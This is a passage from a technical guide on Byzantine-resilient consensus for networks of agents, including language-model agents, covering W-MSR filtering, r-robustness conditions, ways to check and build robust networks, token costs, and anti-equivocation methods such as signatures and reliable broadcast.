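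W-MSR also succeeds against Byzantine agents if the whole network is (2F+1)-robust, a simpler condition that doesn't depend on which agents are faulty. In such a network, for any two groups of honest agents, at least one group has a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. At most F of those neighbours are faulty, so at least F + 1 are honest, as (F+1)-robustness of the honest subnetwork requires.

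(2F+1)-robustness is also enough when faulty members send the same false value to every peer. *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2017) cites a result that any (r+s−1)-robust network is also (r, s)-robust. Setting both r and s to F + 1 shows that a (2F+1)-robust network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. A designer with a (2F+1)-robust network therefore does not have to know whether its faulty members can tell different peers different things, although checking robustness takes a lot of computation in large networks.

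F need not be the same for every agent. If some agents have many more neighbours than others, the designer can assume that at most a fraction f of any honest agent's neighbours is faulty. Each agent then discards up to that fraction of its neighbours' values at each end. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this works if, for any two groups of agents, at least one has a member with more than a fraction 2f of its neighbours outside its own group.

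### The same condition as a partition

Vaidya and colleagues found the condition for Byzantine agents independently and expressed it without the word "robust". Divide the agents into four sets, T, L, C and R. T contains at most F agents, L and R each contain at least one, and C may be empty. For every such division, at least one of these must be true:

- some agent in L has at least F + 1 neighbours in C and R combined;
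- some agent in R has at least F + 1 neighbours in L and C combined.

If T is the set of faulty agents, the honest subnetwork consists of two groups, L and R, and the remaining agents, C. The condition therefore requires the network to be (F+1)-robust after any F or fewer agents are removed. This is the Byzantine row of the table, with the faulty agents counted across the whole network. Anand and Pappas use this form of the condition to decide whether a network of language agents should be able to agree.

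In a second report from the same month, Vaidya and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. The faulty agents are removed, and then each remaining agent loses up to F more incoming links, which represent honest values that the filter may discard. Whichever links are lost, at least one agent's information must still be able to reach all the others. In other words, the remaining links must be enough for agreement in a network with no faulty agents.

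### How an equivocator keeps two groups apart

Suppose the honest subnetwork is not (F+1)-robust. Then it contains two groups, L and R, in which no member has more than F honest neighbours outside its own group. Let every agent in L start with 0, every agent in R start with 10, and any other honest agents start with values in between. The Byzantine agents send 0 to the members of L, 10 to the members of R, and a value in between to the rest.

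A member of L now hears 0 from its own group, 0 from the liars and at most F higher values from other honest agents. It discards all the higher values and stays at 0. A member of R hears 10 from its own group, 10 from the liars and at most F lower values, so it stays at 10. The remaining honest agents stay between 0 and 10, because honest values never leave the honest range. The same thing happens in every later round, so L and R never agree, which proves that the condition is necessary.

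The attack depends on equivocation, because a liar that sends one group's value to everyone adds to the pressure on the other group to move toward it. If the liars had to send 0 to everyone, a member of R that hears them would receive more low values. Once it receives more than F low values, it can no longer discard them all, so it keeps at least one and moves down.

Vaidya and colleagues prove that no other way of averaging does better on the same network, as long as each agent computes its next value only from its current value and the messages it has just received, and never risks leaving the honest range. In their version of the attack, the liars send values just outside that range, such as −1 to L and 11 to R. A member of L then hears 0 from its own group, −1 from at most F agents and higher values from at most F others. Either of these last two sets could be the liars. If the agents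 that sent −1 are lying, the lowest honest value is 0, so the member must not go below 0. If the agents that sent higher values are lying, the highest honest value is 0, so it must not go above 0. It therefore has to stay at 0, and members of R have to stay at 10 for the same reason.

The proof allows each agent's rule to be tailored to the layout of the whole network, so knowing the layout would not be enough to help the agents. They have to do something W-MSR does not, such as relay messages or remember earlier rounds. Yuan and Ishii note that algorithms that detect misbehaving agents can tolerate as many faults as filtering rules in sparser networks.

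### Why a robust network brings the values together

The highest value held by an honest agent never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the two limits differ. Late in the run, the honest agents with values close to the upper limit form one group and those with values close to the lower limit form another, with "close" defined narrowly enough that the groups do not overlap.

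Since the honest subnetwork is (F+1)-robust, one of these groups has a member with at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside it. Say it is the upper group. All those neighbours hold noticeably lower values, and the agent discards at most F values from below, so it keeps at least one of them. That value gets a weight of at least α in the average, which pulls the agent out of the upper group. Meanwhile no other honest agent moves in, because each gives its own value a weight of at least α and so cannot jump all the way to the limit. (The full proof narrows the definition of "close" slightly in each round to make this exact.)

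At least one agent leaves a group in every round, so one of the groups is empty after at most as many rounds as there are honest agents. If the upper group is empty, every honest value is below the upper limit, which is impossible because the highest honest value only comes down towards that limit. An empty lower group leads to the same contradiction. The two limits must therefore be equal, so the honest agents converge.

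For broadcasting liars, LeBlanc and colleagues prove that agents can agree if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust at least once in each block of a fixed number of rounds, rather than in every round. They repeated their fourteen-agent simulation with about half the links, chosen at random, missing in nine rounds out of ten, and the agents still agreed, but more slowly.

How long agreement takes is harder to say. Vaidya and colleagues show that, for a close relative of W-MSR, the spread of honest values shrinks at least by a factor of

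$$1 - \frac{\alpha^{l}}{2}$$

over l rounds, where l is the number of steps in which one group's influence reaches everyone and can be as large as n − F − 1. For twenty agents with five neighbours each, F = 1 and equal weights, α is 1/4 and l could be as large as 18. The guaranteed reduction over those eighteen rounds is then less than one part in a hundred billion. The bound is enough to prove convergence, but a designer who wants to know how many rounds to allow would learn more from a simulation.

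### One liar among three agents, and among four

The smallest networks show how much equivocation matters. Suppose three agents, A, B and E, all hear one another, and F = 1. A and B are honest and hold the values 0 and 10, and E is a liar.

If E can equivocate, it sends each agent that agent's own value. A hears 0 from E and 10 from B, discards the 10 and stays at 0. B likewise discards the 0 it hears from A and stays at 10. This repeats every round, so A and B never agree.

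If E must broadcast and sends 5, A hears 5 and 10. Both are above its own value of 0, so it discards only the larger and averages 0 and 5 to get 2.5. B hears 0 and 5, discards the 0 and moves to 7.5. If E keeps sending 5, they reach 3.75 and 6.25 in the next round, and the gap continues to halve as they approach 5. No other broadcast would keep them further apart. If E broadcasts 0 or less, B moves towards A, and if it broadcasts 10 or more, A moves towards B. Three fully linked agents form a (2,2)-robust network, so the theorem for broadcasting liars guarantees agreement even if E changes its number in every round.

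With a third honest agent, A, B and C hold 0, 4 and 10, and E again sends each agent its own value. A receives 4, 10 and 0, discards the 10, and averages its own 0 with the remaining 4 and 0 to get 1.33. B receives 0, 10 and 4, discards the 0 and the 10, and stays at 4. C receives 0, 4 and 10, discards the 0, and averages its own 10 with the remaining 4 and 10 to get 8.

| After round | A | B | C | Spread |
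|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 4 | 8 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 4 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 4 | 5.78 | 2.96 |

The spread shrinks by a third in every round, and all three values approach 4. They come within 0.1 of one another after twelve rounds. The equivocator slows this convergence but cannot prevent it, because A and C each receive two honest values on the same side of their own and can discard only one of them.

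The original rule of Dolev, Lynch and colleagues is faster here. It moves A to 2 and C to 7 in the first round, and it at least halves the spread in every round whenever all agents hear one another and n is at least 3F + 1. Seven rounds are enough to bring the three agents within 0.1 of one another. In such a network each agent can also work out how many rounds to run, because the values it hears in the first round include every honest starting value. A liar can make an agent run more rounds than it needs, but not too few. If E sent 1,000,000 in the first round, an agent that held 0 would plan for 24 rounds.

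### More robustness than necessary

Four agents can form at most a 2-robust network, even when fully linked. The simple condition requires a 3-robust network when F = 1, yet the agents succeeded, so (2F+1)-robustness is sufficient but not necessary. The condition that matters applies to the honest subnetwork, which must be 2-robust here. Removing the liar leaves three fully linked agents, which form a 2-robust network.

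For all-to-all networks, these conditions translate into minimum numbers of agents:

| F | Against broadcasting liars (2F + 1) | Against Byzantine agents (3F + 1) | For the whole network to be (2F+1)-robust (4F + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

The Byzantine column matches the limit that applies to every protocol, so W-MSR needs no more agents than relaying when every agent hears every other. It needs a stronger network than relaying only when links are missing.

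W-MSR also gives a weaker result than relaying, because the agents agree only approximately. In the five-agent vote, with X written as 0 and Y as 1, A and B start at 0, C and D start at 1, and E sends each agent's own value back to it. With F = 1, A and B move to 0.25 and C and D to 0.75, then to 0.375 and 0.625, and so on towards 0.5. The gap shrinks towards zero, but A and B always stay below 0.5 and C and D above it. If the agents stop after any fixed number of rounds and each picks the nearest option, they split the same way as at the start. W-MSR suits quantities for which an intermediate value makes sense and a small difference does no harm.

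### Why some 2F-robust networks fail

2F-robustness is not always enough, even though four agents manage with 2-robustness when F = 1. For every F, LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2F-robust network in which agreement fails. With F = 1, their network has ten agents, one of which, x, hears only two others. Suppose x holds 0, all the other honest agents hold 5, and one of the two agents that x hears is a liar that always sends 0. Then x hears 0 and 5, discards the 5 and never moves from 0, even though the liar does not equivocate.

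An agent with only 2F neighbours may have F faulty ones that repeat its own value and F honest ones whose values it discards, so its value never changes. Vaidya and colleagues prove that every agent needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours for the group to withstand F Byzantine agents. Every agent in the four-agent network has three neighbours, the minimum for F = 1, but x in the other network has only two. Both networks are 2-robust, so the designer has to look at the honest subnetwork to distinguish them.

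Having 2F + 1 neighbours each is not enough either. Vaidya and colleagues describe seven agents, numbered 0 to 6, in which each hears everyone except the agent numbered just after it (agent 6 does not hear agent 0). With F = 2, each agent has the required five neighbours. Suppose agents 5 and 6 are the liars, agents 0 and 2 hold 0, and agents 1, 3 and 4 hold 10. Agent 0 does not hear agent 1, and agent 2 does not hear agent 3, so each hears only two 10s from honest agents and discards both. Agents 1, 3 and 4 hear at most two 0s from honest agents and discard those. If the liars send each agent its own value, no honest agent ever changes its value. The seven agents would have agreed if they had all 42 one-way links, but removing these seven links removes that guarantee.

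All the conditions above assume that each agent hears from every neighbour before it updates, and the requirements rise further without that assumption. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an agent cannot tell a slow neighbour from a faulty one that will never answer, so it must be ready to update without hearing from F of its neighbours. Vaidya and colleagues state that the F + 1 in their partition condition then becomes 2F + 1, that each agent needs at least 3F + 1 neighbours, and that the group must have more than 5F members. With one Byzantine agent, the minimum group size rises from four to six. A fixed deadline for each round avoids these stricter requirements, provided that honest agents always meet it.

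## Checking a network and building one that passes

A designer who has chosen F, the number of equivocators W-MSR must withstand, can rule out many networks by counting. The group needs at least 3F + 1 agents, and each agent must hear at least 2F + 1 others.

The simplest way to pass is for the whole network to be (2F+1)-robust, and some necessary conditions for this are quick to check. An r-robust network needs at least 2r − 1 agents, because r cannot exceed half the number of agents, rounded up. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that for r of 2 or more, every agent must also receive messages from at least r others. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) gives a minimum of 3r(r − 1)/2 links for an r-robust network whose links run both ways, however many agents it has.

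| F | Robustness wanted | Agents, at least | Neighbours per agent, at least | Two-way links, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 63 |

A network can meet all these bounds and still fail, but one quick calculation can show that a network passes. It uses the Laplacian matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent, each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal, and −1 wherever two agents are linked. Lee and Panagou cite a result that a network with two-way links is at least λ/2-robust (rounded up), where λ is the matrix's second smallest eigenvalue. For the eight-agent network that stalled with F = 2, λ is 4, so the network is at least 2-robust, which is its exact robustness. The bound is weak for long, thin networks, whose λ is close to zero even when their robustness is higher.

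### Testing every pair of groups

When the quick bounds don't settle the matter, the definition itself supplies a test: go through every pair of groups without a common member, and look for a pair in which no agent has r neighbours outside its own group. One such pair proves that the network is not r-robust. Usevitch and Panagou (2019), in *Determining r- and (r, s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, give a formula for the number of pairs, which simplifies to

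$$\frac{3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1}{2}.$$

| Agents | Pairs of groups |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90 |
| 9 | 9,330 |
| 15 | 7,141,686 |
| 20 | about 1.7 billion |
| 30 | about 100 trillion |

A search that checks a million pairs a second takes half an hour for twenty agents and more than three years for thirty. In *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) ran such a search on random networks of 10 to 19 robots and left out larger ones because the search would take too long.

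No known method is fast on every network. Usevitch and Panagou report that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete. A single pair of groups that violates the condition is quick proof that a network fails, but there may be no short proof that a network passes. A fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds for networks of the size that people build from language agents. A program can examine single groups of agents instead of pairs of groups, and twenty agents form only about a million groups. The program lists every group in which no member has r or more neighbours outside the group. The network fails exactly when two listed groups have no member in common. To find such a pair, the program works up from small groups to large ones, recording which contain a listed group.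 Then, for each listed group, it looks up whether the remaining agents contain another.

A network that is not (2F+1)-robust may still pass the exact test for equivocators, which checks whether the network remains (F+1)-robust after removing each possible set of F agents. For nine agents and F = 1, the test requires nine checks of 3,025 pairs each.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Integer programming is a standard technique for problems whose unknowns are yes-or-no choices, and commercial solvers exist for it. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) expresses a network's robustness as

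$$r_{\max} = \min_{b^1,\, b^2}\ \max\Big(\max_i L_i b^1,\ \max_j L_j b^2\Big).$$

Here b¹ and b² are lists of zeros and ones that mark the members of the two groups. Neither group may be empty, and no agent may be in both. $L_i$ is agent i's row of the Laplacian matrix, which for one-way links counts only the agents that i hears. If i belongs to the group, $L_i b$ is its total number of neighbours minus the number inside the group, which equals the number outside. If i does not belong, the result is zero or negative and cannot affect the maximum. Each inner maximum is therefore the largest number of outside neighbours that any member of that group has, and the solver looks for the pair of groups that makes the larger of these two numbers as small as possible.

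The program has 2n yes-or-no unknowns, and in the worst case the solver must work through 2²ⁿ subproblems. In Usevitch and Panagou's tests, solving it was faster than running an earlier exhaustive algorithm. They also give two smaller programs with n unknowns each, one for a lower bound on robustness and one for an upper bound. The lower bound works because, of any two groups without a common member, at least one contains no more than half of the agents. So if every group of at most half the agents is r-reachable, the network is r-robust.

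A solver also lets the designer stop early. It keeps a valid lower bound as it runs, so the designer can accept the network as soon as that bound reaches 2F + 1, or reject it if the solver finds a pair of groups that both fall short. That pair also shows where links are missing. Another of Usevitch and Panagou's programs finds the largest s for a given r. Running it for smaller and smaller r until s is at least r gives the number of broadcasting liars the network can withstand.

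### How the common layouts score

| Layout | Robustness | Broadcasting liars tolerated | Equivocators tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of four or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star whose workers also form a ring (four or more workers) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All-to-all, n agents | n/2, rounded up | n/2, rounded up, minus 1 | (n − 1)/3, rounded down |

In a star, each worker hears only the hub. If a ring is cut into two arcs of at least two agents each, no agent hears more than one agent from the other arc. With F = 1, an agent at the end of an arc discards that one value, so W-MSR can stall on a ring even if every agent is honest. A chain does no better even when each agent reads everyone before it, because the first agent hears no one and the second hears only the first.

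Linking the workers of a star in a ring lets the network tolerate one liar that must send everyone the same value, but not a hub that can send different values to different workers. Suppose half of the ring holds 0, the other half holds 10, and F = 1. A worker at the border holds 0 and hears 0 from one side and 10 from the other. If the hub sends it 0, it discards the 10 and stays at 0, and the hub can send 10 to the other half to keep it at 10. If the hub has to send everyone the same value and sends 5, the border worker hears two values above its own, discards only the 10, and moves towards 5.

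Saulnier and colleagues simulated twenty agents, one of which was a liar that broadcast to all the others. Each honest agent had only two honest neighbours. From the same starting values, the honest agents agreed on 5.4 when the liar kept sending 4 and on 9.5 when it kept sending 11.

### Growing a network one agent at a time

Building a robust network is easier than checking an arbitrary one. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust if a new agent joins and hears at least r of the existing agents. To see why, take any two groups in the enlarged network. If the newcomer is in neither, the original network's robustness still applies. If it forms a group by itself, it has at least r neighbours outside that group. If it is in a group with older agents, one of the two groups already had an agent with at least r neighbours outside its group, and adding the newcomer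 removes none of those neighbours.

To withstand one equivocator, a designer can start with five fully linked agents, which are 3-robust, and link each newcomer to any three existing members. The first five agents need 10 links and four newcomers add 12, so a nine-agent network built this way has 22 links, compared with 36 if every agent were linked to every other. To withstand F equivocators, the starting group needs 4F + 1 agents and each newcomer needs links to 2F + 1 existing members.

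The theorem requires a newcomer to listen to existing members, but they don't have to listen back. If none of them do, nine agents can use 32 one-way links instead of 44 and will still agree. The newcomers' estimates would then have no effect on the original five, which may defeat the purpose of adding them.

Which existing members a newcomer links to doesn't affect the guarantee, but it does affect how many others each member hears. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that newcomers who prefer agents with many links produce the hub-heavy pattern of many real networks, and that the theorem covers this case. If every newcomer in a group of thirty links to three of the original five, those five hear nineteen others on average, while each newcomer hears three.

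The same theorem leads to a design with fewer links when there is at most one equivocator. The agents form a ring, and each is linked to the two nearest on either side. This takes 2n links, or 18 for nine agents. With six or more agents, the network is only 2-robust, so it fails the simple condition, but it passes the exact one. If any agent is removed, the others form a line in which each has links to the two before it. That line can be built by starting with three fully linked agents, which are 2-robust, and adding newcomers with two links each, so the remaining network is 2-robust, as F = 1 requires.

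If the liar must broadcast the same message to all its peers, the line doesn't need to be closed into a ring. Saulnier and colleagues prove that triangulated networks of this kind are (2,2)-robust. The line needs 2n − 3 links, so protecting against equivocation takes three more links here, whatever the size of the group.

The closed ring has a weakness that the grown network lacks. In a ring of ten agents, numbered in order, agents 1 and 6 could both be liars without any honest agent hearing more than one of them. The other eight agents form two groups of four with only two links between them, and the liars can prevent agreement by telling the groups different things. A 3-robust network withstands one liar among each honest agent's neighbours, regardless of the total number of liars.

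### The fewest links for the highest robustness

In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) prove how few two-way links a network of n agents can have and still be as robust as an all-to-all network, and they show how to build one with that few. Their designs use γ, which is n/2 rounded up. When n is odd, γ + 1 agents all link to each other, and each remaining agent links to any γ of them. When n is even, γ agents link to everyone, and the designer then removes the link between some pairs of those γ agents, with no agent in more than one pair. The number of pairs is (γ − 2)/2, rounded up.

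| Agents | Robustness | Links in the minimal network | Links in all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 5 | 33 | 45 |
| 30 | 15 | 323 | 435 |
| 300 | 150 | 33,601 | 44,850 |

The saving approaches a quarter as the group grows. For five agents it is one link, and growing the network from those five to nine agents gives a total of 21 links instead of 22. There may be a 3-robust network of nine agents with fewer links, because Lee and Panagou's proof covers only the highest robustness possible for each group size.

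They also tested the effect of removing one link. In groups of nine and ten agents, two Byzantine agents sent 100 to some peers and −100 to the rest. The honest agents reached agreement in the minimal networks, but failed to once the researchers removed one link from each. A minimal network therefore has no spare links, so a designer who expects connections to drop should add some.

A network that tolerates the largest possible number of lying agents that broadcast needs almost every possible link. With an odd number of agents, every pair must be linked, and with thirty agents, the network needs 428 of the 435 possible links.

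Circulant networks instead spread the load evenly by arranging the agents in a circle, where each listens to the k agents before it. Usevitch and Panagou prove that such a network has robustness of at least k/2, rounded up, for any number of agents. Tolerating one equivocator therefore takes k = 5, which for nine agents means 45 one-way links, equivalent to about 22 two-way links. The seven agents that failed with F = 2 did so because each could not hear the next one. They form a circulant network with k = 5, so they would have been safe with one equivocator and F = 1.

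### What the links cost in messages and tokens

Each two-way link carries two messages per round. Language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers usually pay by the token. Suppose each message has 300 tokens, enough for a number and a short justification. Nine agents would then read the following numbers of tokens.

| Nine agents | Messages per round | Tokens read per round | Equivocators tolerated |
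|---|---|---|---|
| Star whose workers form a ring | 32 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Ring with links to the two nearest on each side | 36 | 10,800 | 1 |
| Grown from five fully linked agents | 44 | 13,200 | 1 |
| Circulant, k = 5 | 45 | 13,500 | 1 |
| Minimal network for robustness 5 | 60 | 18,000 | 2 |
| All-to-all | 72 | 21,600 | 2 |

The number of links affects only how much the agents read. An honest agent writes one message per round and the software copies it, so nine agents write 2,700 tokens in every layout.

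With nine agents, the choice of layout changes token use by a factor of two. With thirty, the difference is larger. All-to-all debate takes 261,000 tokens per round, a network grown from five agents takes 51,000, and the ring with extra links takes 36,000. But sparse networks need more rounds. In a ring of thirty, a value moves at most two places per round, so it takes eight rounds to reach the agent opposite. If every newcomer links to three of the original five agents, any two newcomers share at least one neighbour, so a value can pass between them in two rounds.

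Keeping old messages can use more tokens than adding links. Ten rounds of all-to-all debate among nine agents take 216,000 tokens if each agent reads only the latest messages, and 1,188,000 if it rereads the whole history each round. W-MSR uses only the latest values, so the software can discard older messages. If the agents exchange only numbers, ordinary code can run the rule without querying a model, and extra links add little overhead.

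### Repairing a network that fails

Adding links is the most direct repair. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an extra link never lowers robustness. The new link should give an agent in one of the two groups that failed the test another neighbour outside its group. Other pairs of groups may also fail, so the designer has to test again after each addition.

Saulnier and colleagues repaired networks without a search by linking every agent to its neighbours' neighbours. They started from networks that link robots with adjoining territories, all of which are (2,2)-robust, and proved that adding these links once makes any such network of five or more robots (3,3)-robust. Of a hundred random layouts, 81 reached (4,4)-robustness. For nineteen robots in two lines, the repair raised the number of links from 35 to 66, out of a possible 171.

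If new links are impossible, agents can relay values over the links they have, but a liar can falsify what it passes on. Suppose F = 1 and a liar sends an agent its own value of 1,000, plus two more values of 1,000 that it claims to have relayed from others. The ordinary filter discards one of the three and keeps the other two. Yuan and Ishii designed a version of W-MSR that takes each value's route into account. It keeps discarding extreme values as long as F agents could have produced all of them. Here all three values came through the same neighbour, so it discards all three.

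This rule lets some networks pass that would fail without relaying. Each agent must know the network's layout up to the maximum number of relay steps. Yuan and Ishii limit their guarantee to liars that tell every peer the same thing, but they cite earlier work that handles Byzantine agents in a similar way. Relaying cannot make a star or a plain ring safe from an equivocator, because their connectivity is below 3.

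Relaying can also require more communication than the direct links it replaces. In the ring where each agent has four neighbours, two-step relaying brings each agent 16 values per round, 4 directly and 12 relayed. In an all-to-all network of nine, each agent receives only 8. Robots with short-range radios may have to relay, but a developer whose agents communicate through software can usually add the links instead.

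The third option is to accept a network that is robust only in some rounds, as in the fourteen-agent simulation with missing links. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a network is good enough against equivocators if it is (2F+1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds. The theorem is useful when messages get lost, but it does not offer a way to save money, because only the robust rounds count towards the guarantee and the agents could just as well stay silent in the other rounds.

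A designer who wants every round to count can make the network more robust than the minimum. If each agent loses at most k incoming links in a round, robustness falls by at most k. To withstand one equivocator while any agent may miss one message per round, the network should therefore be 4-robust, which requires at least seven agents.

### Setting F too high or too low

An agent with a higher F discards more of what it hears, so setting F high to be safe can prevent agreement. Saulnier and colleagues tested whether robots could agree on a meeting point with no liar among them. The robots succeeded with plain averaging and with F = 1, on both the original network and the one with extra links. With F = 2 they succeeded only on the network with extra links, because some robots on the original had just two neighbours and could discard everything they heard. Likewise, the eight-agent network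 that stalled with F = 2 withstands an equivocator with F = 1.

Setting F too low can be especially harmful on dense networks. In another simulation by Saulnier and colleagues, two of a hundred robots were liars and the rest used F = 1. On the sparser network, the honest robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them heard from both liars. On the denser network, they drifted to one liar's value. The extra links made the network more robust, but they also let more robots hear from both liars. Raising F to 2 on the denser network solved the problem.

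F should therefore be at least the number of liars the designer expects and at most the largest value for which the network has passed a test. If the designer expects more liars than that, changing F cannot help, and the network needs more links or more agents.

The test also has to account for the direction of each link. Usevitch and Panagou show a network that has connectivity 4 if link directions are ignored but is only 1-robust. Diagrams of multi-agent systems often show a line between any two agents that interact, even if one only gives instructions and never reads a reply. For robustness, an agent's neighbours are the agents whose values it receives.

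## Stopping an agent from sending different versions

A designer can stop agents from sending different versions, rather than add agents and links until the group withstands an equivocator. The designer can use a channel that all neighbours hear, digital signatures, an extra exchange of echoes, or a tamper-evident log. An equivocator then becomes a broadcasting liar, which tells all its neighbours the same thing. Three agents can cope with one such liar, where four would otherwise be needed, and W-MSR needs only an (F+1, F+1)-robust network.

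### A channel that every neighbour hears

Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, worked out what a network needs if every message reaches all of its sender's neighbours in the same form, as a radio transmission does. Exact agreement despite F liars is possible if and only if

$$\text{every agent has at least } 2F \text{ neighbours} \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa \ge \left\lfloor \tfrac{3F}{2} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

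where κ is the connectivity. The proof covers choices between two options, made in synchronous rounds on two-way links, by agents that all know the layout.

| F | Agents: private links / broadcast | Connectivity: private links / broadcast | Neighbours per agent: private links / broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 2 | 7 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
| 3 | 10 / 7 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 6 |

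Broadcasting mainly reduces the number of agents needed. It saves few links, because each agent needs only one fewer neighbour. With F = 3, thirty agents need at least 90 links instead of 105.

A ring meets the condition for F = 1, although it cannot withstand one equivocator. Khan and colleagues explain why with five agents, numbered 1 to 5 around the ring. Agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 by two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5. If agent 3 alters the message, agent 4 receives two different copies and cannot tell which is right. Agent 2, a neighbour of agent 3, hears the altered version and reports it to agent 1. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 altered the message or agent 2 is lying about it. Either way, the one liar is agent 2 or 3, so agent 5 is honest, and agent 1 can trust whatever reaches it from agent 4 through agent 5.

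The argument relies on neighbours overhearing what a relay sends, so software that imitates a broadcast channel has to copy each relayed message to all of the relay's neighbours, including the one that supplied it. The argument also relies on agents relaying messages, so it does not help W-MSR, which does not relay them and can stall on a ring even when every agent is honest.

The protocol that works under the exact condition is slow. It runs one phase for every possible set of up to F liars, and each phase can last as many rounds as there are agents. For thirty agents and F = 3, that is 4,526 phases of up to thirty rounds each. If the connectivity is at least 2F, another protocol finishes in a number of rounds proportional to the number of agents. The exact condition already requires this connectivity for F = 1 and F = 2. For F = 3, the required connectivity rises from 5 to 6, but this need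 not require more links because every agent must have six neighbours anyway.

Many groups mix the two kinds of channel. For example, workers may post to a common channel while an orchestrator can also write to each of them privately. Khan and colleagues cover this case too. If at most t of the F faulty agents can equivocate, and t is at least 1, the connectivity must be at least ⌊3(F − t)/2⌋ + 2t + 1, and every set of up to t agents must have at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. The smallest possible group therefore has 2F + 1 + t members, one more for each agent that can equivocate. With F = 3, it grows from seven to ten as t goes from 0 to 3. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Hypergraphs* (2021) gives an exact condition for the more general case where only some of an agent's neighbours may share a channel.

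### Signatures turn two versions into evidence

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether it has changed since. An agent can still sign conflicting messages, but its peers can catch it by comparing them. Suppose E sends a signed vote X to A and a signed vote Y to B. When A and B forward these to each other, each holds two conflicting votes that only E could have signed. Lamport and colleagues note that both then know E is a traitor, which they could not establish from unsigned reports.

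A single round of forwarding is not enough, because the liar can send a message too late for it to be forwarded. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that E can send nothing in the first round and then send a signed X to A alone in the second. A accepts X but has no time to forward it, and B has received nothing.

Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, closed this gap by requiring more signatures on messages that arrive later. In round k, an agent accepts a value only if k different agents have signed it, beginning with the original sender. It then adds its own signature and passes the value on. After F + 1 rounds, each agent uses the value it accepted if there is exactly one, and a fixed default otherwise.

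E's late message now fails because it carries one signature and needs two. If E is the only liar, the second signature has to come from an honest agent, which would already have forwarded the value to everyone. In general, F + 1 signatures include an honest one. Each agent forwards at most two values from any sender, since two are enough to show that the sender lied, so the number of messages grows only with the square of the group size. In their 1983 journal paper, Dolev and Strong reduce the number of messages to the order of nF. They also prove that exact agreement still takes F + 1 rounds with signatures, even though a liar can now do little undetected except fail to pass messages on.

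This procedure delivers one sender's value consistently, no matter how many agents lie. For a joint decision, every agent takes a turn as the sender, and all honest agents end with the same list of votes. In the five-agent vote that E split, E's entry becomes "no valid vote" on every list, and A, B, C and D all see the same tie. But liars can outvote honest agents on a common list, so the group needs an honest majority, which takes at least 2F + 1 agents.

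Agents need fewer links with signatures than with a broadcast channel. Lamport and colleagues show that agents who sign their messages can agree if the honest ones form a connected network among themselves, which a connectivity of F + 1 guarantees when there are F liars. For one, two and three liars, that is a connectivity of 2, 3 and 4, compared with 3, 5 and 7 for unsigned private messages. Sparse networks take longer because a signed value may have to pass through many honest agents. With one liar among seven agents, a ring takes six rounds and an all-to-all network takes two.

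The method assumes that every agent knows everyone's public key, that honest agents' private keys stay secret, and that messages arrive on time. A message's validity depends on when it arrived, but Decentralized Thoughts points out that an agent cannot prove to an outsider when it received something. A judge agent that reads the signed messages after the debate can see that E signed two votes, but it can't always work out what the group was entitled to decide.

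### Echoes instead of signatures

Bracha's reliable broadcast, from the 1980s, uses no signatures or deadlines and prevents honest agents from accepting different versions of a message. It needs more than 3F agents and links on which the receiver knows who sent each message. Decentralized Thoughts (2020) gives the steps and proofs. The steps for four agents and F = 1 are as follows.

| Step | What an agent does | Messages |
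|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The sender sends its message to the other three | 3 |
| Echo | Each agent repeats to the others the first version it received from the sender | 12 |
| Ready | An agent announces that it is ready to accept a version once it has three echoes of it, or two "ready" messages for it | 12 |
| Accept | An agent accepts a version once it has three "ready" messages for it | 0 |

One broadcast among four agents sends 27 messages over the network. Each agent also counts its own echo and "ready" message, but these do not travel over the network. *Interactive Consistency in practical, mostly-asynchronous systems* (2014) gives the formula 2n² + n, which comes to 36 for four agents because it includes the messages agents send to themselves.

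Suppose D is a liar that proposes X to A and Y to B and C. A echoes X, while B and C echo Y. X has only one honest echo, so it can't reach three even if D echoes it too. If D echoes Y to B, B has three echoes and announces that it is ready for Y. If D then does nothing more, B's announcement is the only one, and nobody accepts anything. If D instead tells C that it is ready for Y, C has two "ready" messages and sends its own. A then has two, from B and C, and does the same. All three honest agents accept Y, even though D proposed X to A.

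Honest agents can never accept two different versions, because each version would need echoes from three of the four agents. Any two groups of three share at least two agents, at least one of them is honest, and an honest agent echoes only once. The lower threshold of two for "ready" messages ensures that if one honest agent accepts a version, the other honest agents eventually do too.

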